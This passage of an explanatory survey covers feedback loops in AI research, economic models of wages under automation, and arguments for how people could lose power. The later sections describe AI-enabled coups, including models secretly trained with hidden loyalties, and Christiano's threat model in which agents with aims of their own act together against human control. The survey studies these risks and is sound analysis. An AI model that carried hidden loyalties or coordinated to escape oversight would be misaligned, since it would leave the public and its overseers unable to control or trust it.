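Davidson and Houlden reply that software has improved quickly in recent years even though the number of full-size experiments companies can run has not grown, because models have become much larger as compute has increased. They also cite interviews by the AI 2027 team, in which AI researchers expected a tenfold cut in compute to slow their own progress by only 40%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula above gives an 82% fall in research input for the same cut. The interviews therefore suggest that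 compute is easier to replace than the pessimistic case assumes, but nobody has tested the researchers' expectations by actually cutting their compute.

A separate problem is that many past improvements to algorithms pay off only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once a company runs out of training compute to use them on. Past estimates of software progress would then be a poor guide to a world with a fixed number of chips. However, researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected more compute every year. AI researchers with fixed compute would have a reason to look for other kinds.

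More debate about the same historical data is unlikely to settle the matter. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the estimates of r come from weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments are the best way forward. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

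### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

The calculations so far begin with AI doing all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is while people still do much of it. They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

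- the returns to research effort, which is r again
- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the extra AI capability that comes from better algorithms

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. They estimate the third quantity at 6.5 from the relationship between compute and index scores. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

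The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Put another way, a 1% gain in software efficiency has raised research effort by about 0.56%, compared with 1% in the fully automated model. The paper concludes that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

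They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers people's work but not the chips that research also needs. Both points suggest that the current feedback is even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and AI has been getting more useful in research. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold.

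The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is rising tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The feedback would then already be strong enough. But research inputs may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are rising that quickly, each unit of effort is producing less, and the threshold should be higher.

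In a METR note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is probably most useful for its list of what AI companies would have to publish to improve the estimate, above all how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. The authors found almost no data on the agents' share.

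### Bursts and narrow gains

Progress could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. For example, if AI could reduce only half of the costs of training a model, the total cost would only halve even if AI made that half free. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, because AI is likely to be better at some parts of the work than at others. Some parts also have little room for improvement, such as code that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed and so can get only twice as fast.

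*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly and cheaply, but sending it back to the same tree achieves little. METR found this pattern when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than the gains from paying people did. The result for agents comes from a single run, but if the pattern is general, running many more copies of today's agents would add little to AI research.

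Cunningham and colleagues also model the case in which AI excels at AI research but not at most other work. They separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that most of the economy needs, and show that software efficiency could explode with little effect on economic output. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all skills at once, although a narrow system might discover a better way of learning that carried over to everything else.

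### Feedback through chips and money

Feedback can also come through hardware. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which run more copies and train better models. Todd considers the evidence for this loop stronger than for the algorithmic one. Each doubling of investment in chips has historically led to about five times as much computing power. Leading AI companies' compute has been growing by 3 to 4 times a year, and their revenue by 4 to 5 times.

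Robots could extend the loop to physical production. If robots could build factories, solar panels and more robots, the workforce could grow with the economy, as human populations no longer do. Todd cites an Epoch AI calculation in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each make total output grow by 30% a year.

Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add up, so several loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration could sustain one together. If the algorithmic loop had a strength of 0.6 and the loops through revenue added 0.5, the total would be 1.1, above the threshold of 1. A shortage of compute for experiments would also matter less, because the supply of compute would be growing.

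But building chips and power stations takes longer than copying software. Investors also finance much of what AI companies spend, so the loop could break if investors lost confidence, even while the technology was improving. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Weak and strong recursion

Writers use the term recursive self-improvement so loosely that Whitfill and Cunningham avoid it in their own technical work.

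Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and works at OpenAI, distinguished two kinds of recursion in November 2026, giving his personal view. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input for making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball believes that no technology has done this. He was responding to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. He suspects that people usually specify those tasks, and concludes that the finding is evidence of weak recursion only.

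Ball wants laws that keep people in control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Such a ban would also stop companies from using AI for safety research and to monitor other AI systems. His employer would lose a lot from a ban, though the argument doesn't depend on that. He accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress than any so far and make the leading systems considerably more dangerous.

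Ball's distinction is about who directs the research, while the growth equation is about how fast the research progresses, and the first does not determine the second. AI systems that designed their successors without human help would still make slower and slower progress if r were below 1. Progress could accelerate at a company whose staff chose every goal, if its agents did enough of the remaining work. A law requiring people to direct AI research would therefore rule out strong recursion but would not necessarily slow AI progress.

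## Economic models of human work and wages

If an agent can do a person's whole job, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than the agent costs. Economists disagree about how much work agents could take over completely, how quickly, and who would own the machines that did it.

### The cost of an agent as a ceiling on wages

Suppose an accelerator rents for $2 an hour and runs 20 agents at once, so each agent costs $0.10 an hour. If an agent works as fast and as well as a bookkeeper, nobody will pay a bookkeeper more than $0.10 an hour. If the agent needs ten hours to do one hour of human work, that limit rises to $1. If someone earning $50 an hour also has to spend six minutes checking the result, the limit rises to $6.

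The rent for chips can change too. At a human wage of $30 an hour, 20 agents replace labour worth $600 an hour. While there are too few chips to replace every bookkeeper, companies will bid the rent up towards $600, and the ceiling on bookkeepers' wages will stay close to $30. The ceiling falls as manufacturers produce more chips and the rent drops towards the cost of making and powering them. A company with no competitors could also keep the ceiling above the cost of running an agent, for example by charging $5 an hour for an agent that costs it $0.10. Bookkeepers could then earn up to $5 an hour, and the company would make $4.90 on every agent-hour it sold.

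This ceiling applies only to work that agents can do from start to finish. Wages can stay above it in jobs that include tasks AI cannot do, especially if those tasks limit total output. Scarce compute raises the ceiling itself, as in the example. Some buyers may also value a product or service because a person provided it. The main economic models differ mostly in which of these conditions they assume and for how long.

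### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into tasks far smaller than those in a job description and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level keeps rising. A unit of capital (machines, buildings and compute) does the same work as a unit of labour in tasks below that level, while only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

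Automation then raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks that people still do. But it also lowers wages by crowding people into fewer tasks, which reduces the value of an extra hour of their work. The first effect is stronger early on, but the second eventually overtakes it. Labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches K ÷ (K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. That share is 50% when there are equal amounts of each, and 91% when there is ten times as much capital as labour.

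The next table applies their formula to an economy with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. Output and wages are both 1 when machines do nothing.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

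Wages rise almost sevenfold, then lose 85% of their value as automation goes from 82% to 91%. A long period of automation with rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

The table holds capital fixed. In reality, automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra capital makes labour scarce again. Whether wages rise depends on which is faster, automation or the growth of capital. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases, starting from an economy in which machines already do 61% of tasks.

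| Case | Assumption | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | They grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
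| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover in about year nine |

In Korinek and Suh's model, the outcome for wages depends first on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines can eventually perform all of them, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. If there are always harder tasks left to do, the outcome depends on the speed of automation. In their simulation, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year. Faster automation raises wage growth until the share is shrinking by 9% a year, and lowers it beyond that point. At 15%, wages grow by 6% a year, and above 18% they fall to the return on capital and stay there. These thresholds illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts,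 because they depend on a productivity figure that Korinek and Suh picked for the simulation.

Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. If a fixed resource such as land or minerals receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. That simulation leaves out inventions that get more from the same land. In another version of the model, AI also automates research, and the resulting technical progress raises both wages and the returns to capital.

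### Wages tied to the price of compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, asks what happens after AI can do everything. He assumes that some finite amount of compute can replace any kind of human work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Output cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or customer support, is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

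In this model, companies eventually automate all the bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back a growing economy. People may still do some of it alongside AI, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Either way, a worker can earn no more than the value of the compute needed to replace them in the most demanding task they do. If a surgeon takes 50 times as much compute to replace as a bookkeeper, and the bookkeeper's limit is $0.10 an hour, the surgeon's is $5. People in supplementary jobs earn less than their limit, since companies would otherwise automate those jobs too.

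Compute keeps growing and the number of people does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even at 10¹⁸ each, ten billion brains would perform only 10²⁸. Efficient software would make labour's share fall sooner. The agents in the earlier example of a million accelerators needed 10¹³ operations a second each, so matching a person would take at most a thousandth of the compute that the brain estimates imply.

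A common reply, based on the principle of comparative advantage, is that people will specialise in whatever they do relatively well, just as a poor country can trade profitably with a rich one that is better at making everything. Restrepo answers that comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise. When one side is big enough, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. People would still gain by concentrating on the work that saves the most compute, but AI would also do that work.

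Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. He imagines a small group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce as before. They could earn the old wage there, so a competitive economy must pay workers as a group at least that much. Some individual wages could still fall. The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, but in practice the group would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and rents together would rise even if it did not, though a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

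The guarantee is consistent with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages, because Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute. In the table above, the wage after full automation is 1, the same as with no automation. The collapse is from the peak in between, when people had a lot of machinery to work with and machines could not yet replace them. Present-day workers are somewhere on the way up to such a peak or past it, so a guarantee that wages will not fall below their starting point may do little to protect them.

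The path there depends on whether compute or software limits automation. If compute is scarce, companies automate a job only when its wage is high enough to justify using the chips, and wages adjust gradually. If chips are plentiful and software is the obstacle, a new system can suddenly take over a task. Workers who can do only that task then lose the premium they earned while nobody could replace them. Li and Bye estimate that at the end of 2027 agents will work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The world has more than three billion workers, which suggests that compute would be scarce at first, but a company could still use those agents to replace one profession very quickly.

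### Weak links in production

Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies the models of AI research, thinks full automation is much further away. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that production is a chain of tasks limited by its weakest link. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can do the inversion very quickly.

The chain is another case of low elasticity of substitution. Suppose a product requires ten equally important tasks, with one worker on each and an elasticity of 0.5. If machines do nine of the tasks in unlimited quantities and one worker stays on the tenth, output rises only tenfold. If the other nine workers can all move to the tenth task, output rises 100-fold, and nearly all the income goes to labour because nothing else is scarce. Weak links therefore both slow growth and support wages. But workers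 gain only if they can move to the remaining task, and the gain lasts only until machines can do that task too.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Automation mattered this much because machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. They then model a future in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks holding back output.

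These results are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". The calibration also relies on machines that each took over a narrow set of tasks. An agent that matched the best experts at nearly all cognitive work could remove many weak links within a few years, including deciding which matrix to invert. Physical work, legal approval and customers' trust might remain weak links, and the model does not show for how long.

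*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. It quotes a projection from an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper that AI would raise output by only 4% by 2040. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones is cautious even though he accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly. He also warns that weak links could make AI's dangers arrive sooner, because someone who uses AI to damage a single link, such as the financial system, can harm everything that depends on it.

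### The cost of checking

Checking what agents have done is the most obvious candidate for a lasting weak link. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the transition to AGI around it in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their theory, the cost to automate a task falls quickly as compute gets cheaper and AI systems accumulate knowledge. The cost to verify it, which is what people spend on establishing that an agent did what they wanted, falls slowly because checking takes human time and experience, and because some mistakes take years to show up. As a result, the gap between the work agents can do and the work people can afford to check keeps growing. The paper calls this the measurability gap and sorts work into four zones.

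| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and his co-authors use the two costs to explain why AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. A long, high-stakes project is much harder to judge, even if an agent can complete it cheaply.

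Companies have an incentive to use AI agents' work unchecked when others bear most of the losses from its faults. Suppose a report is worth $60 to a company, an agent writes it for $1, and an expert charges $80 to check it. One report in 50 contains a fault that causes a loss of $5,000, an average of $100 per report. The company loses $21 on each report if it pays for checking, and $41 if it skips the check and has to cover all the losses, so it has no reason to use the agent. But if customers and other outsiders bear nine-tenths of the losses, the company makes $49 on every unchecked report, while society as a whole still loses $41. Competitors that refuse to do the same will lose business.

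Economic statistics would count those reports as output. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while its real usefulness falls. They want liability rules that make companies pay for the harm, which would remove the incentive in the example. They also want governments to treat the means of checking as a public good.

The supply of people who can check AI's work may shrink just as demand for them rises. Experts develop their judgement by doing routine work when they are young, which is the work companies automate first. Senior staff also make themselves easier to replace by writing down what they know to help train AI systems. Using AI to check AI instead gives false confidence when the copies share the same blind spots, as in the earlier example of three reviewers who all miss the same fault.

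The theory predicts that wages will depend on whether anyone can measure the work rather than on how much education it needs. Pay for a difficult job with clear measures of success would fall towards the cost of compute, even if the job used to be prestigious. People who set agents' goals, check the results or accept legal responsibility for them would earn more. There could be many such jobs if millions of agents each needed regular checking.

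The theory assumes, without measurements, that checking work will stay expensive. Some work is far easier to check than to do. For example, a computer can test a program or verify a formal mathematical proof. A company can also inspect only a sample of its agents' work, which works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If one result in 10,000 is disastrous, a company that inspects 500 has about a 5% chance of finding one. The theory is therefore most convincing for work in which rare mistakes do great damage, and much less so for routine office tasks.

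### An economy in which people and AI do not trade

A more extreme argument is that very capable AI would contribute nothing to people, because the two groups would not trade. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models agents, human or artificial, that buy from and sell to each other. Each agent spends fixed fractions of its money on its own products and on everyone else's. A table specifies how much benefit each buyer gets per dollar from each seller. The agents care only about their average benefit over an infinite future, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of spending choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

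With two agents, trade requires each to get at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Suppose B spends all its money on A's products. If A buys everything from B in return, money passes back and forth and A holds half of it on average. If A buys almost nothing from B, nearly all the money ends up with A. Buying from B therefore halves the amount A has to spend, so each dollar must bring at least twice the benefit. If the other agent's products bring only 1.8 times the benefit, the only equilibrium is no trade. Even when trade would benefit both agents, no trade remains an equilibrium, because an agent that buys from one that never buys back runs out of money.

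The superintelligence result involves two powerful AI agents and two humans. Every buyer, human or AI, gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either human. The AI agents therefore never buy from humans, so the money humans spend on AI products never returns to them. A human who keeps buying from AI eventually runs out of money. In every equilibrium, then, the humans trade only with each other and get no benefit from the superintelligent agents.

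The mathematics captures a real problem, since people who have nothing to sell to AI companies cannot keep buying from them out of earnings alone. But several of the assumptions are implausible for a real economy:

- **Prices do not adjust.** The benefit per dollar from human work stays the same however poor people become. In a market, people short of money would charge less until someone found their work worth buying. That is why wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model.
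- **People earn money only by selling.** The model has no dividends, rents, taxes or transfers. A pensioner who owns shares in an AI company could buy its products forever without selling it anything.
- **The amount of money is fixed, and only the infinite future counts.** A person who spends her savings on a cure for cancer is better off even if the money never returns, but the model gives that benefit no weight.
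- **All buyers rank the sellers in the same order.** That rules out a customer who prefers a human musician.

Cai and colleagues plan to add a growing money supply and agents that also value the near future. The current model shows what could happen if human prices could not fall and nobody outside the AI sector owned any part of it, so it is weak evidence that superintelligence would be useless to people.

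### Who receives the income

When wages fall, income falls only for people who live on wages. In the last row of Korinek and Suh's example, labour receives 1 of the 11 units of output and the owners of capital receive 10. If everyone owned an equal share of the capital, each person would receive 11 units, which is more than total output per person when wages peaked. The income of someone who owned no capital would fall from 6.8 units to 1.

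Taxes and transfers could make up the difference. If a few people owned all the capital, a 58% tax on its income, paid out equally to everyone else, would bring workers back to 6.8 units. If output later grew fivefold and wages did not change, an 11% tax would be enough. By these calculations, the hardest period would be early on, when wages had collapsed but the economy had not yet grown much. The calculations ignore the tax's effect on investment, which drives growth and could allow wages to recover.

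Restrepo mentions that governments could tax the owners of compute to fund a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute the income from it. Both approaches depend on governments choosing to share this income, even if workers have lost much of their bargaining power. Jones expects the amount available for redistribution to be enormous if AI changes everything, but he asks what would happen to developing countries. A country with no AI companies or data centres would have little compute income to tax, but its workers would still have to compete with cheap AI agents.

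Market power also affects how income is divided. Most of these models assume that competition passes the savings from cheap agents on to customers. That may not last if agents make markets more concentrated, as Hadfield and Koh suggest. They also cite laboratory experiments and studies of real markets in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If AI companies did the same, people would pay more for goods that cost very little to produce, and more of the income would go to those companies' shareholders.

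### What continued employment would require

Past automation destroyed many occupations and created others. Korinek and Suh think this is weaker evidence than it seems that people will find new work again, because a new occupation combines old abilities in a new way. For example, writing instructions for AI models was a new job, but it consists of setting a goal, drafting, reading and evaluating, all of which people did before. AI that had mastered every basic ability could do a new job as soon as someone invented it. New occupations therefore help workers only if they include something AI still cannot do or is not allowed to do.

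Demand for human company and human-made things could provide such work. As machines make other goods cheap, people have more money left for services that still need a person. Economists call the resulting rise in the price of those services the Baumol effect, and Jones notes that it can keep labour's share of income high. If households always spent 30% of their income on work they wanted people to do, labour would receive at least 30% of that income however large the economy became, and wages would grow with it.

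For that to happen, buyers would have to keep preferring people even when AI was better and cheaper. Jones points out that chess is more popular than ever, although a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen. Restrepo is sceptical. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from the best medical AI because it lacked a human touch, and he expects enough compute to make up for almost any such shortcoming. Chess fans want to watch a person play, while parents want their child to recover, and most present jobs seem closer to the second case because customers are paying for a result. Chess also supports few full-time professionals. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model in which workers differ in skill, an ever smaller group earns ever higher wages while most workers lose out.

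Laws and customs could reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also benefit workers considerably, but society would give up a growing fraction of its potential output.

Workers would also need time to change jobs. A bookkeeper cannot become a live performer or an expert auditor in a month, and training for either would be a poor investment if AI might take over that job too. In both Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's, workers fare much better in a slow transition than in a fast one. The agents most likely to speed up AI research would leave workers the least time to adapt, because faster research would speed up the transition.

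## Arguments about how people could lose power

Falling wages would not by themselves take away people's power. A retired teacher earns no wage, but she can vote, own shares and sue her landlord. There are three arguments that people could lose these powers too: institutions might gradually stop depending on people, a small group might use AI to seize control, or AI systems might take control themselves.

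Writers often call all three "losing control", which causes confusion. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Eli Lifland of the AI 2027 team wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee's reply that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean something as mild as gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz also distinguishes a visible takeover from a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. People might go on voting and running companies for some time afterward.

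### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Firms, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI removes that need, and competition punishes organisations that go on relying on people.
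3. When people lose influence in one of these systems, they become easier to ignore in the others.
4. People cannot win back the influence they have lost.

People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people matters more. Cafés sell the coffee people like because customers have money, which most of them earn by working. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, a strike that stops half of that work costs it 40% of its revenue. If AI companies pay most of the tax and people's work brings in only 10%, the same strike costs it 5%.

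The best evidence that governments answer less to people whose work they don't need comes from states that depend on income from oil or similar sources, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Many governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work but do vote. Established institutions can therefore protect people whose work the state doesn't need. But pensioners have working relatives, and Norway still needs people to staff its army and ministries. No state has ever managed without human work, so nobody can test this idea directly.

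The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that produce and pass on ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so Sydney is only weak evidence that a culture could continue without people.

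Competition affects some organisations much more than others. An exporter whose managers insist on approving every decision could lose its customers to a faster rival within a year or two. A passport office has no rival, and a court can go on using human judges for as long as the law requires it. However, Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries with such rules will fall behind countries without them, and that firms will try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them. They regard limits on AI's role mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them together. The premise that competition will push organisations to hand decisions to AI is therefore strong for traded goods, and probably for armies, but weaker for courts and local councils.

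Losses of power in one system can spread to others. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. But the same links let a government break up a company that has grown too powerful, so the links alone do not show who will influence whom. The argument is more convincing about redistribution. If people lived on government transfers instead of wages, they would depend on the government for their living just when it no longer needed them for revenue.

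The last premise is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food or energy. Relative disempowerment is much easier to believe. People with votes and property would have strong reason to act long before food ran short, and they would fail only if the state could already predict and suppress their protests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or a failed public service could interrupt that progress by turning voters or investors against AI.

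Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and become extinct as a result. He thought most of that risk fell between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgement, and the four premises can't be used to calculate a probability.

### Owners, voters and AI representatives

One objection is that people would still own companies and elect governments. Even if an AI system ran a company perfectly, the company would still have to pay dividends to its shareholders, and they could replace the system.

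Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy owned most of the country's wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but lost power to entrepreneurs because new wealth grew much faster than old wealth. Suppose landowners hold 95% of all wealth and theirs grows by 2% a year, while the new industry's grows by 20%. The landowners' share falls to 42% after 20 years and 13% after 30, even though nobody has taken any of their land. The example applies to people who own houses and farmland, but not to people who own shares in the AI companies, because their wealth would grow along with the industry.

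Owners also need to understand a firm's decisions in order to direct it. A shareholder who cannot follow those decisions can dismiss the firm's AI manager, but has to ask another AI system whether the replacement is better. Voters would have the same difficulty with laws that AI systems wrote and interpreted. Legal control would still be useful because it lets people stop what they can see is harmful, but it would give them little say over decisions they cannot judge.

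AI could also help people keep up. If each person had an agent that faithfully represented their interests, it could read laws, question managers and negotiate with other people's agents. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing such agents. Millions of people might even use them to reach agreements they could never arrange on their own, such as a joint refusal to buy from a company.

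One argument is that society can drift away from people's interests even if every AI agent does what its user asked. If every employer's agent correctly advises replacing staff, each employer gains from doing so, but all of them lose customers when enough people are out of work. Agents would also be unequal, since a company could afford far more compute for its agents than a citizen could. Even an agent that negotiates well could get little for someone who has nothing to withhold. Faithful agents would therefore help people more with coordination than with bargaining power.

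### Seizure by a small group

In gradual disempowerment nobody needs to want power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider people who do want it. They argue that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control, even in an established democracy. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from the institute that published the work, the likeliest plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. The argument has three premises:

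1. Anyone who seizes power today needs many other people to cooperate, and those people can refuse.
2. AI agents could do the work of the people who might refuse.
3. A small group could secure the agents' obedience, or keep the best agents for itself, before anyone stopped it.

History supports the first premise. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on others to keep power, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. If agents do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. Real plotters choose their allies carefully, and undecided people tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so the first figure greatly understates how often coups succeed, but a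 plot that needs fewer helpers is still easier to carry out.

Whether agents could do enough of the work depends on the kind of coup. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three kinds. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces if those forces already relied heavily on AI. A private group could build its own AI-controlled force, but it would need weapons factories, which are hard to hide. An elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. This third kind would need the least hardware, because most of the officials who might refuse to prosecute an opponent or to falsify an election result do office work. The leader would still have to overcome courts, local governments and the opposition.

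The third premise covers three ways to control the agents, and each has a different weakness.

AI agents have singular loyalties when they openly obey the head of an institution. If a president orders 10,000 officials to break the law, each official decides separately whether to obey, but 10,000 copies of a model will mostly respond to the same order in the same way. Whether the copies obey then depends on how developers have trained the model to treat illegal orders. Training it to refuse them would remove much of the danger, but the model would have to judge what is legal, sometimes when the government it serves disagrees.

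Someone could give a model a hidden loyalty by secretly training it to serve them while behaving normally for everyone else. Changing the weights once would affect every copy, and agents that designed their successors might pass the loyalty on. Auditors could look for it, but they might never test the model in the circumstances that would reveal it.

Exclusive access means that a few officials in a company or government keep for themselves AI that is superhuman at weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking. They would need a lead over their rivals, and faster progress would make a short lead more valuable. If AI research ran at ten times its usual pace, a company six months behind would lack progress that used to take five years.

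Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that tampering with one model would not compromise all of them. However, a leader with several suppliers could give illegal work to whichever model was least likely to refuse it.

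A coup by people could lead to a takeover by AI. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep the AI under control. If the agents had aims of their own, the plotters would have removed the main obstacle to the agents achieving those aims.

### The argument for AI takeover

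Paul Christiano made the best-known recent case that AI systems might seize power for themselves, in three public lectures and an interview in November 2026. He helped invent a method used to train modern chatbots and leads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but says he speaks only for himself.

*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the lectures. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and call the shots on Earth as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including an American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. His case needs four premises:

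1. Companies will soon run huge numbers of agents that outperform people at the work on which power depends, including AI research.
2. Training will give some of those agents aims that conflict with human control.
3. Many copies will act on those aims together.
4. People will notice too late, or will be unable to stop them.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that the world could have billions of such systems in four years, if progress since 2018 is a guide. This is plausible because, if the capacity to run agents kept growing at its recent rate, the number would pass a billion within three years, even starting from Li and Bye's lowest estimate for the end of 2027.

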